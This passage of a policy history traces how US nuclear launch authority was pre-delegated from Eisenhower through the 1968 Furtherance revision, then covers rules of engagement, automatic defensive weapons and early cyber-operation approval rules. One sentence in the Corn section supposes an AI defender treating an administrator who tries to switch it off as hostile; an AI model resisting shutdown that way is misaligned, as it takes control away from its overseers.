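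John F. Kennedy first heard of the advance authorisations from an official who favoured them. On January 19, 1961, the day before the inauguration, Eisenhower's staff secretary, General Andrew Goodpaster, showed him the book containing them. Goodpaster explained their "great value" in ensuring that the country could not be caught by surprise, according to his own note in the National Security Archive's *Memorandum for Record* (1961).

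Within two weeks, McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned in a memo that a subordinate commander who faced substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) quotes the memo. In the Democracy Now! interview *The Doomsday Machine*, Ellsberg said that he had briefed Bundy on the subject that month and that Bundy found it fairly shocking. Kennedy nevertheless left the instructions in force through the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

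Washington is known to have narrowed the authority under pressure only once, during the Cuban missile crisis. According to the National Security Archive, planners feared a raid by Soviet bombers based in Cuba, and the rules for the Florida area allowed air defence units to use only conventional explosives. General John Gerhart, who ran North American air defence, pointed out that he already had authority to use nuclear weapons and asked whether the new rules changed it. He added that in most places his Nike-Hercules missile units had no conventional warheads. The Joint Chiefs of Staff kept the limit, except if a pattern of attacks elsewhere showed that a wider war had begun.

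The units sent to Florida had conventional warheads on all 72 of their missiles, but an army check elsewhere found only two conventional warheads at each of 34 sites. After six years of standing permission, the military had armed itself on the assumption that the permission would always be there. Extending the Florida rule to the whole country would have left most of these batteries with almost nothing to fire. Even a permission that is easy to withdraw on paper can become hard to withdraw in practice once forces are equipped to rely on it.

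By January 1963 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, opposed pre-delegation. He told other officials that month that it was "not in the US interest", because a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. He thought only the president should decide how to respond. The National Security Archive suggests that the missile crisis may have persuaded him, because the Air Force had blundered by test-firing an intercontinental missile during it.

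Fourteen months later McNamara nevertheless recommended that Lyndon Johnson approve an updated version. In his memo of March 14, 1964, which the Office of the Historian printed, he described the changes as simpler formatting and newer terminology. Censors have removed nine lines of the memo, and he may have repeated his objection in them. Johnson approved the instructions on March 26, on the understanding that they were basically the same as Eisenhower's. He asked Bundy to discuss with McNamara and the secretary of state whether the instructions needed a substantive review, and Bundy postponed the question until the military had finished some studies.

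*U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) includes notes from a meeting earlier that month that show confusion about whom a commander should call. According to the notes, the vice president would take charge if officers could not reach the president, and if there was no vice president, "then the power is in McNamara's hands". There was no vice president in 1964 because Johnson had succeeded Kennedy. By law the Speaker of the House came next, ahead of McNamara and every other cabinet member. In the worst case, the military would have been taking orders from someone who was not the lawful president.

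As far as the released papers show, none of the three presidents gave the instructions an expiry date. Each new administration inherited a working arrangement, and ending it would have required someone to argue that the country should be slower to respond. Bundy and McNamara both had doubts and were senior enough to make that argument, but the instructions stayed in force.

### The four emergencies

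The one-page summary that Bundy wrote for Johnson on September 23, 1964, gives the clearest account of what commanders could do. It describes four situations.

| Emergency | Duty to contact the president | Permitted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States by air or through space | None, if the delay would make it impossible to prevent the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
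| Imminent missile attack on the United States from the sea | None, if the delay would make it impossible to prevent the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States | Every effort | The Soviet Union, by strategic attack |
| Major assault on major American forces at sea or abroad | Every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

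Bundy attributed the difference to where the weapons would go off. Strikes on land would do enormous damage to civilians and industry, while explosions in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas would hit only military forces. Eisenhower had believed this made the decision "a very much less serious matter". Timing also mattered, because a defensive shot is useless if it comes late, while retaliation can usually wait.

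The distinction is sensible but incomplete, because it covers only the damage the American weapon would do and omits the Soviet reply. A nuclear strike on a submarine in mid-ocean might kill only its crew, but if the submarine had not been about to fire, an American officer would have started a nuclear war on his own judgement. The word "imminent" made this a real danger, because an officer applying it had to predict what the submarine would do next.

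The fourth emergency contains a large exception, because an officer had to keep trying to reach the president only while he could do so without losing his command. If an armoured assault was about to overrun him, he might have to try for only a few minutes before he could answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons. Bundy had warned Kennedy about a similar situation in 1961. The ban on hitting the Soviet Union was meant to keep such a battle from turning into a general war. The National Security Archive points out that this depended on Soviet cooperation, and that Soviet leaders publicly rejected the idea of limited nuclear war.

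### What Johnson told the public

Bundy wrote his summary because President Johnson had just misled the country. During the 1964 election campaign, the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, raised the subject of nuclear pre-delegation. Johnson responded in a speech in Seattle on September 16 that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons.

Six days later Bundy told Johnson privately that this position was not accurate and was open "to the charge of deception". He said Johnson could either stick to the Seattle speech or acknowledge that instructions already existed for some "very specialized contingencies". Bundy preferred the second option, according to the State Department historians who annotated his memo. The next day he sent the summary of the four emergencies and suggested that the difference between military targets at sea and cities on land might be useful in public statements,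 but Johnson did not correct the record.

General Partridge had said in 1957, more or less, that a president who decides in advance has still decided. Bundy, who knew the instructions better than almost anyone, evidently did not think that argument would work as a defence of the Seattle speech.

Advance authority was also less secret than Johnson's answer implied. Partridge had described the air defence authority in a national magazine, and the *New York Times* had reported it in October 1958. Quarles then complained that Partridge's command had received an order to stop discussing the subject. Partridge replied that the order was so loosely worded that he had not been sure it applied to him. By 1964 the public record included the air defence authority but not the authority to retaliate.

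It is hard to find a military reason for publicly denying that the arrangement existed, because a secret authority cannot discourage an enemy from trying to kill the president. The motives in the papers are political. Dulles had worried about allies, and in 1958 the State Department had argued that there was great political advantage in the president being seen to keep control. Because of the denial, voters in 1964, who were asked to choose between the candidates partly on nuclear judgement, got a false answer about who could use the weapons.

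### Furtherance

The instructions came to be code-named Furtherance. On October 14, 1968, between discussions of the Vietnam War, Clark Clifford, who had replaced McNamara, recommended that Johnson make three changes to them. *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968) covers the exchange in about a page. Clifford explained that the instructions existed in case the president "has been killed or cannot be found".

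Under the old orders, he said, an attack on the United States would bring a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. Under the new ones, the response could go to either country but not both, and it could be limited, because an attack might be small or accidental. Commanders would also answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons instead of nuclear ones. Finally, they would receive a second document, a reference guide to American nuclear agreements with other countries, which dealt with the problem Dulles had raised ten years earlier.

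Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, called the change essential and the old arrangement "dangerous." Every general and admiral who spoke agreed, and Johnson approved the change the next day.

The notes don't include any explanation from Rostow, but Clifford's remark about accidents makes the danger plain. Suppose a single Soviet missile, fired by mistake, destroyed Washington. The president would be dead or missing, so the condition for using the authority would be met. The surviving commander's orders would call for attacks on the whole of the Soviet Union and the whole of China, even though China had done nothing. The Soviet Union would presumably fire back with everything it had left, and by 1968 it had enough to devastate the United States. Burr cites an estimate for the war plan of the early 1960s that put the dead at 108 million in the Soviet Union and 104 million in China.

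In this example the trigger works as intended, since there has been a nuclear attack and nobody can reach the president. The problem is the permitted response, which was the same size whatever had happened. A great deal of care had gone into deciding when commanders could act, but apparently very little into giving them a proportionate response.

Burr describes the change on conventional attacks as a step towards a policy of never using nuclear weapons first. The change was limited because it bound only commanders acting without the president. A president who was alive and reachable could still order a first strike. But it removed the West German case, where a general cut off from Washington might have started using nuclear weapons on his own.

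The revision also gave the commander more to decide. Before, he had only to decide whether to carry out the response, but now he had to work out which country had attacked and on what scale, possibly with Washington destroyed and his communications failing. If he was mistaken, he might hit the wrong country, though he would hit only one. The change seems worthwhile, but it relied on the judgement of the person who held the authority, as Eisenhower's version had.

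The 1968 papers also give a few details about sub-delegation. The instructions to the four commands with the largest nuclear responsibilities (continental air defence, the bomber and missile force, the Pacific and Europe) set out how "personal authority" would pass to someone else if the commander was unavailable. Eisenhower had wanted to approve each sub-delegation, but by the end of the Johnson administration it was part of the standing orders.

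### Two summaries that do not match

Bundy and Clifford both described to Johnson the instructions he had approved in March 1964, but their accounts are hard to reconcile.

| | Bundy, September 1964 | Clifford, October 1968, on the old orders |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to an attack on the United States | A strategic attack on the Soviet Union | A full nuclear response against the Soviet Union and China |
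| Force of the instruction | The commander is "authorized" to retaliate | The response "was ordered" |
| Reply to a conventional attack | Allowed against hostile forces abroad, but not against the Soviet Union itself | Nuclear, with no targets given |
| Small or accidental attack | Not mentioned | No exception |

The 1959 instructions to the bomber force, as the State Department published them, authorised retaliation "against the enemy identified as responsible for the attack". Johnson believed his version was much the same. It is hard to see how that wording could become an order to strike China for something the Soviet Union had done.

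The instructions may have changed between 1964 and 1968. Lists from the Johnson Library show that officials exchanged papers about Furtherance from 1965 to 1967, and most of those papers are still closed. When Bundy wrote about retaliation for a nuclear attack, the Soviet Union was the only plausible attacker, because China did not explode its first nuclear device until three weeks later, in October 1964. But if somebody added China later, it is odd that Clifford did not say so.

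A better explanation is that Bundy described the permission and Clifford described what would happen when someone used it. A commander who retaliated would have carried out the existing war plan rather than choosing his own targets. The first version, completed in 1960, called for striking the Soviet Union, China and their allies together. General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, objected that it was unfair to attack China if it had done nothing. A later version let the president withhold the attack on any one country. Burr infers that the 1964 Furtherance instructions contained no such provision for commanders acting alone. If he is right, sparing China required an order from the president, and the instructions applied only when there was no president to give one.

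The drafts of the 1950s refer constantly to "Sino-Soviet" forces, as though Moscow and Beijing were one opponent. When Eisenhower asked in 1958 why the text mentioned only the Soviet Union, Quarles assured him that it did not rule out an attack on China. "The enemy identified as responsible" may have been meant to cover the whole bloc, and nobody revised the phrase after the two countries split.

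This is still guesswork. It does not explain why Bundy wrote "authorized" and Clifford said "ordered", unless one of them was speaking loosely. Clifford's words are also known only from an aide's notes. Burr's own word for the old response, "automatic", is a little stronger than the wording in the notes. He is also unsure which war plan required the nuclear reply to a conventional attack. The full text of the 1964 instructions would probably settle the question.

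In 1964 Johnson asked his closest adviser what his commanders could do. The answer was short, clear and apparently honest, but it left out the feature his advisers would later call dangerous. If the war-plan explanation is correct, he could have found that feature only by examining the plan that the authority set in motion.

### The case for keeping control at the centre

McNamara argued in 1963 that only the president could be trusted to tell an accident from an attack. Acting on that argument required a way to stop other people from using the weapons and a way to keep the president alive and in contact.

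Coded locks, formally called permissive action links, could do the first. In July 1961 the State Department backed an "interlock" device of this kind, according to The President and the Bomb's *Atomic Stockpiles Memorandum*. A presidential memorandum on locks for weapons in NATO countries followed in June 1962, and by March 1963 the project had the highest national priority, according to The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*. The government fitted the locks first in Europe and later in other regions.

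Such a lock would have stopped the major at Kunsan, as long as nobody there had the code. A commander with pre-delegated authority who also had the code could still have used the weapon. Pre-delegation could therefore continue, but the locks could limit it to the people who were supposed to have it. They gave the government a physical way to enforce the limits on sub-delegation that Eisenhower had tried to impose with certificates and sealed orders.

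Keeping the president in contact was harder. The Defense Department's civilian leaders planned a command centre deep under Washington that could serve as a wartime seat of government. It would have cost $310 million and taken five years to build, according to the Office of the Historian. The Joint Chiefs objected that a version for 50 people would only keep its occupants alive, and that even one for 300 would be too small for military purposes. Sceptics pointed out that the president already had command posts on an aircraft and a ship. Congress provided little money, and by 1966 the project was all but abandoned. Pre-delegation, by comparison, cost almost nothing, which may help explain why it lasted.

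According to one account in the National Security Archive's papers, a president once had at least three or four hours to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but the spread of missiles cut this to 15 minutes. The account describes even 15 minutes as unrealistic, because a submarine could attack without warning. Better radar and satellites could restore some of the lost time, but not enough for a long discussion.

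The strongest reason for central control is that retaliation can often wait. Missile submarines hidden at sea would survive a first strike, so the country loses little by spending an hour looking for the president or a successor. An attack could still kill every lawful successor, so from the Carter and Reagan years onwards the government made elaborate plans to keep one of them alive. These plans serve the same purpose as pre-delegation but leave the decision with a civilian.

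It is unclear how far this replaced the older arrangement. According to the National Security Archive, Bruce Blair, a Brookings Institution analyst who studied nuclear command, found that pre-delegation continued at least until the late 1980s. Blair also reported that the Clinton administration rolled it back, which would make sense because the danger of a surprise attack had receded with the end of the Cold War. But the released instructions stop in 1968, so outsiders cannot check his report against them.

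### Other nuclear states

The Soviet Union faced the same choice in Cuba in 1962. Its commander there, General Issa Pliyev, had short-range nuclear weapons that he could have used against an American landing, and no coded locks prevented him from using them without permission. In September the defence ministry drafted an order that would have let him use them if an invasion was under way and he lost contact with Moscow. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, never signed it. When the crisis broke in October, Moscow told Pliyev to prepare to fight without nuclear weapons, and then repeated that he could not use them without its approval. A Soviet general, Anatoly Gribkov, caused alarm in 1992 by saying that Pliyev had held the authority, at least for a time. The written orders suggest that the leadership considered delegation and decided against it as the danger grew. They don't show what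 Pliyev would have done if the Marines had landed and he had lost contact with Moscow.

The later Soviet system Perimeter, better known as Dead Hand, required physical signs of a nuclear explosion as well as a loss of contact with the leadership. An ordinary communications failure therefore could not trigger it, whereas one might have led to nuclear use under the American instructions for the Atlantic. The officer in Perimeter's bunker was much more junior than the commanders Eisenhower chose, and would have had little information beyond what the system gave him. But Perimeter's designers still kept a person in the launch process, as American lawmakers who want to ban AI from launch decisions are trying to do.

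In Britain, each new prime minister writes a letter by hand to the commander of every missile submarine, with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the government. The letter stays in a safe on board, and officials destroy it unread when the prime minister leaves office. The prime minister can order retaliation, forbid it, or leave the choice to the commander, and the enemy doesn't know which. British crews can fire without a code from shore, so the arrangement depends on their discipline. Its best feature is that every new prime minister has to make a fresh decision, whereas Kennedy could leave Eisenhower's instructions in place by doing nothing.

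North Korea's 2022 law has a much looser trigger than any of these, because the nuclear command system only has to be endangered, rather than destroyed, and the leader doesn't have to be killed. A conventional raid on a headquarters might qualify, and perhaps a cyber attack on its communications. The law doesn't make clear whether the "automatic" strike would come from machines or from officers following a plan, though Kim Jong Un's new constitutional power to delegate suggests officers. American or South Korean planners who want to disable a radio station have to consider whether doing so could trigger a nuclear strike.

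### What is still secret

The March 1964 instructions are available only with most of their text cut out. Censors have also withheld the date the 1968 revision took effect, and the available papers don't define the "limited response" it allowed. Johnson's staff passed the file to Henry Kissinger, the incoming national security adviser, but the record doesn't show whether Richard Nixon kept the policy. Ellsberg had heard that Nixon renewed the authority with changes, but this is hearsay.

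The reasons for the secrecy have not always been clear. The one-page record of the Furtherance meeting took nine years to obtain. Burr also found that reviewers had blacked out a paragraph about the president's control over the war plan, although the government had released the same paragraph in full in the late 1990s. Some of the caution may have been better justified. When a review panel released Eisenhower's instructions in 2001, the Pentagon apparently objected that parts of them related to war plans still in effect. Burr wrote in 2012 that the public record did not show whether any form of pre-delegation had survived, and nothing released since then has settled the question.

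## Military rules: self-defence without asking, by people and by automatic weapons

Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read his nuclear instructions. The Standing Rules of Engagement, by contrast, let every American unit commander, from a destroyer captain to a lieutenant with a platoon, use force in self-defence without asking permission. A commander has an "inherent right and obligation" to defend the unit, so one who waits for approval while an attacker closes in may be breaking the rules.

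The latest public version of the rules is an instruction from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, CJCSI 3121.01B, dated June 2005, which stays in force until someone rescinds it. The military was already drafting a revision when Corn (2016), in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?*, criticised the rules. Gary Corn was then the top lawyer at US Cyber Command and had worked on the draft. But *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter in a 2020 handbook for army lawyers, still describes the 2005 text as current, and the Department of Defense (2023) released a censored copy of it in answer to a freedom of information request. A newer version may exist, since much of the document is secret, but the core rules on self-defence are unclassified.

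### What lets a commander fire

The trigger for self-defence is a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property that the government has designated. Hostile intent is the threat of an imminent use of force against any of them. Both definitions also cover force meant to impede the mission of American forces. For example, a foreign crew that used force to stop an American ship from recovering a sunken missile would commit a hostile act, even if the crew did not want to harm the ship.

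The word "imminent" matters most because it determines how early a commander can shoot. Under the rules, people at any level can judge whether an attack is imminent, based on all the facts they know at the time. Imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous".

The response must then be necessary and proportionate. Force is necessary only while the other side keeps attacking or threatening, so a commander may pursue an attacker who continues but not one who has given up. Proportionate force may be greater than the attacker's, as long as its nature, duration and scope don't exceed what a decisive response requires. A frigate under machine-gun fire from a speedboat could sink the boat with a much bigger gun, but could not then shell the harbour the boat came from. If there is time, the commander should first warn the other side and give it a chance to stop.

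The rules don't set a level of certainty, so commanders have to use their judgement. The enclosures on sea and air operations warn that "no list of actions will, in all cases, define hostile intent".

This changes once a senior authority declares a force hostile. American units may then attack its members without waiting for a hostile act or a sign of hostile intent. *Rules of Engagement* describes this as a shift from conduct to status, because soldiers no longer have to judge what a person is doing, only whether the person belongs to the force. They must still spare anyone who is surrendering or too badly hurt to fight. A single decision by a senior official thus authorises thousands of later shots in advance. Censors have removed the paragraph that sets out who can make this decision.

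### What stays higher up

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Defending the unit and other US forces nearby | The unit commander |
| Limiting self-defence by individual members of the unit | The unit commander |
| Defending the nation and, in some cases, American civilians and property | Unit commanders, but only as a classified appendix allows |
| Defending foreign forces or civilians | The president or the defence secretary |
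| Permitting specially restricted weapons or tactics | The defence secretary or a regional or other top commander, depending on the measure |
| Adding restrictions for a particular mission | Commanders at any level |

The last two rows concern supplemental measures, a numbered list of changes that commanders can make or request for a mission. *Rules of Engagement* says that the measures at the top of the hierarchy mostly grant permission, while those at the bottom only restrict it, because the rules are permissive, meaning that a commander on a mission may use any lawful weapon or tactic that nobody has restricted. A commander who tightens rules that the defence secretary approved must report the change to the secretary as soon as practicable. Most systems of delegation require a report when someone uses a power, but this one also requires a report when someone restricts it, presumably because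 a unit that hesitates can also lose lives.

One appendix comes closer to pre-delegation in the strict sense. It covers the defence of American civilians at sea when there is no time to contact higher authority or communications are failing. Because the apparent attackers may be a coastguard making a lawful arrest, the commander must first establish whether there is hostile intent, exactly where the incident is happening and what legal authority a foreign state has there, and should try to ask the foreign force what it is doing.

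The enclosure on space comes closest to the idea of containment. Any commander who controls a satellite may move it, turn it or switch it off to protect it. Using force in space is more restricted. Commanders should prefer local, temporary and reversible effects. They should also avoid interfering with another country's missile-warning satellites, because a country that suddenly lost them might think a nuclear attack was coming.

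### One ship and one aircraft

The following example is invented. An American destroyer is sailing in international waters near a country with which relations are tense but peaceful.

| Time | Distance (nautical miles) | What the crew learns | What the rules mean for the captain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 64 | An aircraft is approaching at 8 miles a minute and sends no identification signal | Identify it by any means available |
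| 12:02 | 48 | It matches no flight plan and does not answer the radio; the nearest fighter is 15 minutes away | Keep calling and warning, since nobody can intercept it in time |
| 12:04 | 32 | It descends and turns towards the ship | Judge whether this shows hostile intent |
| 12:05 | 24 | Its radar locks on to the ship | Fire if an attack now looks imminent |
| 12:06, first ending | 16 | It launches a missile | This is a hostile act, so defend the ship |
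| 12:06, second ending | 16 | It turns away | The threat has ended, so hold fire |

The captain never has to call anyone, but before firing he has to consider several innocent explanations listed in the air enclosure. The aircraft may be an airliner, its crew may be lost or in distress, a hijacker may have taken over, or the pilot may be a defector who needs safe passage. The descent at 12:04 could be an attack or a damaged aircraft looking for somewhere to come down. The radar lock is stronger evidence because airliners don't carry radars that guide missiles, though a military pilot might lock on just to harass the ship. The public can't tell how much weight the rules give the lock, because the released text is censored partway through a sentence on when missile-carrying aircraft may show hostile intent.

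The formula for deciding whether to act without approval also works for deciding whether to act without more information. Suppose that waiting one more minute at 12:05 would raise the chance of a missile hit by 50 percentage points if the aircraft is attacking, and that a hit would kill 40 sailors. If the aircraft is instead an airliner with 200 people on board, the extra minute would give the captain an even chance of recognising it. If he counts all lives equally, he should fire only if he is at least 83% sure that the aircraft is attacking. If the only innocent possibility is a stray drone with nobody aboard, a much weaker suspicion is enough. The rules leave this judgement to him, although his obligation is to his own ship. American captains have made both mistakes in the Persian Gulf. In 1987 the captain of the *Stark* held fire and two missiles hit his ship, and in 1988 the captain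 of the *Vincennes* ordered the shooting down of what turned out to be an airliner.

### The rules at home

Troops who guard bases or help the police inside the United States follow the Standing Rules for the Use of Force instead of the rules of engagement. Air and sea missions to defend the homeland normally still follow the rules of engagement, so the captain would have much the same authority off the coast of Virginia.

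| | Abroad | At home |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and tactics | Any lawful one that nobody has restricted | Only those the rules approve, unless the defence secretary approves more |
| Amount of force | Enough to respond decisively | The minimum necessary, normally as a last resort |
| Deadly force | No separate test | Only if lesser means have failed or are not reasonable |
| Commanders' power to change the rules | They can tighten them and, for some measures, loosen them | They can only tighten them |

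Both sets of rules use nearly the same definitions of hostile act and hostile intent, and the same loose definition of "imminent". They differ mainly in the response they allow. At home, the person on the other side is usually a civilian, and police are often nearby. The home rules do allow deadly force to protect some property, such as nuclear weapons or a utility the president has designated as vital to public safety. The commander on the spot may also classify things like portable missiles and explosives as dangerous enough to qualify.

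### Corn's objection to a single standard

The rules began in 1981 as instructions for the Navy. American and Soviet ships shadowed each other constantly, and the Pentagon wanted to protect its aircraft carriers from a surprise attack without letting a captain start a world war over a minor provocation. According to Corn, the terms "hostile act" and "hostile intent" came from the law on when one state may use force against another. The Pentagon extended the rules to all its forces in 1986, and later versions applied the same terms to the defence of small units and individuals.

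Corn thinks this was a mistake. A soldier guarding a food distribution point after an earthquake may have to defend himself against a desperate crowd, but the crowd isn't attacking the United States. His authority to shoot, like a police officer's, comes from the state, which can limit it. Corn argues that calling self-defence an "inherent right" in the rules has led many officers to believe that no order can restrict it. He points to Lieutenant Michael Behenna, who shot a detainee in Iraq during an unauthorised interrogation and said that the man had lunged for his pistol. A court-martial convicted Behenna, and 37 retired generals, admirals and other senior officers asked the Supreme Court to overturn the conviction, arguing that a soldier in a combat zone should not lose the right to self-defence.

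Corn's complaint about "imminent" matters most for standing authority in general. Lawyers traditionally relied on a formula from an 1837 dispute with Britain over a burned steamboat, the *Caroline*, which said the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". The 2005 rules dropped the requirement that the threat be immediate. Corn traces the change to President George W. Bush's 2002 security strategy, which argued for striking dangerous enemies before anyone knew when or where they would attack. He leaves open whether that makes sense for a country, but objects to giving a platoon the same latitude.

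In Fallujah in 2004, the Marines' orders declared no force hostile and limited them to self-defence. But the same orders presumed that anyone openly carrying a weapon was showing hostile intent, so the Marines could attack such people on sight. In Afghanistan, NATO kept the older definition of "imminent" and had separate rules for attacking people who posed a less immediate threat, which required approval from higher up. A military lawyer told Corn that units often skipped the request and called the strike self-defence under the broader American definition. Some units lured insurgents into attacking so that they could shoot back.

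This is a risk with any standing authority. If one permission requires a call for approval and another doesn't, people in a hurry will use the second for cases it wasn't meant to cover. Fewer decisions will then go through the approval chain, even though it remains in place.

Corn's evidence is cases and interviews, so it doesn't show how common this was. He also believes that the laws of war would have justified the great majority of these attacks on other grounds. He worries more about habits spreading to places where there is no war. For example, soldiers from the 82nd Airborne Division arrived in Haiti after the 2010 earthquake with a view of self-defence, brought from Afghanistan, that an army lawyer considered overly aggressive.

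He suggests that individuals should use deadly force only as a last resort, against violence likely to cause death or serious injury. This would remove the clause about impeding the mission. That clause would be especially risky for an AI defender, which might classify an administrator trying to switch it off as hostile.

### The case for keeping it simple

A guard with a few seconds to decide whether to shoot the driver of a speeding truck has no time to work out whether the driver is attacking the guard, the unit or the nation. The single standard also lets the military train everyone the same way. In 1983, American Marines in Beirut carried two cards with different rules for different places. A bomber drove into their compound and killed 241 Americans, and a Pentagon commission concluded that the two cards had contributed to a mindset that left the Marines less ready for such an attack.

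Some lawyers also defend the merger in principle. Charles Trumbull's *The Basis of Unit Self-Defense and Implications for the Use of Force* describes the legal scholar Yoram Dinstein's view that a platoon returning fire differs from a whole army doing so only in scale, because the state is responsible for both. Trumbull disagrees, because governments have to report acts of national self-defence to the UN Security Council, and it would be strange to do so every time guards fired tear gas at a mob.

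Two other military lawyers, John Cherry and Michael Rizzotti, think the single standard can make soldiers too cautious. In the Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021), they point out that someone who has just left a firefight is usually no longer an imminent threat, so self-defence doesn't allow a soldier to shoot them. The laws of war may still allow it, because they let soldiers attack civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. But in 2007 the military gave more than 150,000 troops in Iraq a card that mentioned only hostile acts and hostile intent. Cherry and Rizzotti worry that troops trained this way will hesitate in a larger war.

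Both complaints can be right, because a unit that wants to attack can stretch the definition, while a soldier who fears a court-martial reads it narrowly. Corn's replacement rule is about as short as the current one, so outside a war the rules would stay about as simple. In a war, soldiers would need a second rule for attacking people who aren't an immediate threat, and the experience in Beirut suggests that having two rules has drawbacks. The objection matters least for the destroyer captain, because Corn accepts that an attack on a warship is normally an attack on the nation.

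### Weapons that fire by themselves

Some attacks are too fast for a captain to stop, even without having to ask permission to fire. A missile flying just above the waves at 300 metres a second might appear over a ship's radar horizon about 28 kilometres away, which leaves roughly a minute and a half. If the ship's longer-range weapons miss, a gun with a range of 1.5 kilometres has only the last five seconds to hit the missile.

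Phalanx is such a gun. It searches for and tracks targets with its own radars. Once the crew puts it in automatic mode, it checks whether an object's speed and course make it a threat to the ship and, if so, opens fire without anyone approving the individual shot. It corrects its aim by tracking its own bullets and stops when the target is no longer a threat.

Aegis, the combat system on American destroyers and cruisers, connects a powerful radar to long-range missiles. The crew writes rules in advance, called doctrine statements, which can specify a target's speed, height, distance, direction and identity. In most modes a person still has to approve the launch, but in the most automatic mode Aegis fires at anything that meets the criteria unless someone stops it. Operators of Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air defence system, can also approve each launch or let the system fire by itself.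 Automatic firing is most useful against ballistic missiles because they arrive so quickly.

In all three systems, a person decides beforehand when to enable automatic fire and, to varying degrees, what counts as a target. The machine then determines from measurements alone whether the trigger has occurred. According to the rules of engagement, no list of actions can define hostile intent in all cases, but an automatic weapon needs such a list. For example, it can measure how fast an aircraft is descending but can't detect that the pilot is a defector.

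Whoever enables automatic fire therefore has to account for what the machine cannot judge. This is often manageable for Phalanx, because few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at the speed of a missile, and the gun can't hit anything more than about a mile away. The same setting on Aegis could cover a large area of sky with airliners in it, so the crew needs much tighter criteria. Identification can also fail, as it did in 2003, when Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft that the system had mistaken for missiles.

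An operator watching a missile 60 kilometres away might be able to stop a mistaken launch, but an operator with five seconds probably won't work out what the gun is shooting at in time to stop it.

### What Directive 3000.09 asks of the human

The Pentagon's main policy on such weapons is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot have met that definition for decades when in their automatic modes.

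New autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts several kinds, including weapons for local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks. A time-critical attack leaves too little time for a person to approve each shot, and a saturation attack involves more targets than a crew can handle at once. To qualify, a weapon must meet four conditions:

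- An operator supervises it and can stop it.
- It selects objects such as missiles as its targets, and not people.
- It defends only its immediate surroundings.
- It protects a base or vehicle with people in it.

Each condition reduces the harm from a mistake or increases the benefit of speed. The 2023 version also exempts some weapons that protect unmanned vehicles, which is harder to justify because delay would mean losing a vehicle, while a mistake could still kill someone.

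Under the 2012 version, unmanned craft carrying weapons that relied on an operator to choose targets also must not start choosing their own if they lost contact. Under Eisenhower's instructions, by contrast, a commander who lost contact with Washington could gain more authority. Both choices make sense if the government trusts the commander's judgement more than the machine's.

For autonomous weapons in general, the directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate", which could mean that a person approves every shot, watches and is ready to switch the system off, or only turns it on beforehand. The phrase also leaves open how much time and information the person needs, and how many weapons one person can supervise. American diplomats have defended this flexibility by arguing that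 the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. They have a point, because a rule requiring approval for every shot would make Phalanx useless. But the flexibility also means that a weapon might comply with the directive even if its operator never had a realistic chance to intervene.

The Pentagon had trouble interpreting its own policy. According to Lawfare, some officials saw the 2012 review process as a bureaucratic barrier to building any autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that when the revision came out, Michael Horowitz, the official responsible, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase about human judgement still lacks a clear definition and that a Senate committee has tried to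 supply one.

The 2023 text may already be out of date. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and told it to review the policy every year, according to *Defining Autonomy* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. *Defining Autonomy* also argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover software that combines sensor data, picks targets and decides when to strike, even if a separate drone or missile does the shooting. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours a more modest update. The wider definition would at least draw attention to the software that judges whether the trigger has occurred, where an automatic defender is most likely to go wrong.

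Both the 2012 and 2023 versions of the directive exclude cyber systems, so neither would cover an AI agent that defends a computer network. The government has separate rules on who may act in cyberspace and how quickly.

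## Official documents: how presidents loosened approval of cyber operations

American presidents decide who may approve an attack on a foreign computer network, mostly in secret memoranda. Barack Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20) required government agencies to agree on such operations first. In 2018 Donald Trump replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which let the defence secretary approve many of them without going back to the White House. Another memorandum, signed by Trump on August 12, 2026, lets private companies carry out operations against foreign criminals.

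These documents deal mainly with planned operations. A destroyer captain may have two minutes to decide what to do about an approaching aircraft, whereas a military hacking team can spend months getting into a network before it acts. Delay still matters, because the network's owner may close the hole the team came in through. But the harm from delay usually builds up over days or weeks, which leaves more time to consult people.

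### Obama's directive and its emergency exception

*President Biden's Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations* (Lin, 2022) describes PPD-20, which Obama signed in October 2012, as the first known White House policy on offensive cyber operations. The directive is still formally classified, but Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, leaked it in 2013, and anyone can read it online.

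Under PPD-20, an offensive operation needed consensus among several departments, including Defense and State. The leaked text required the president's approval for some operations, such as any likely to cause deaths, serious damage to property, retaliation against the United States or serious harm to its foreign policy. Agencies also normally needed the consent of any country where they expected an operation to have effects, except in some cases of self-defence or military action the president had approved.

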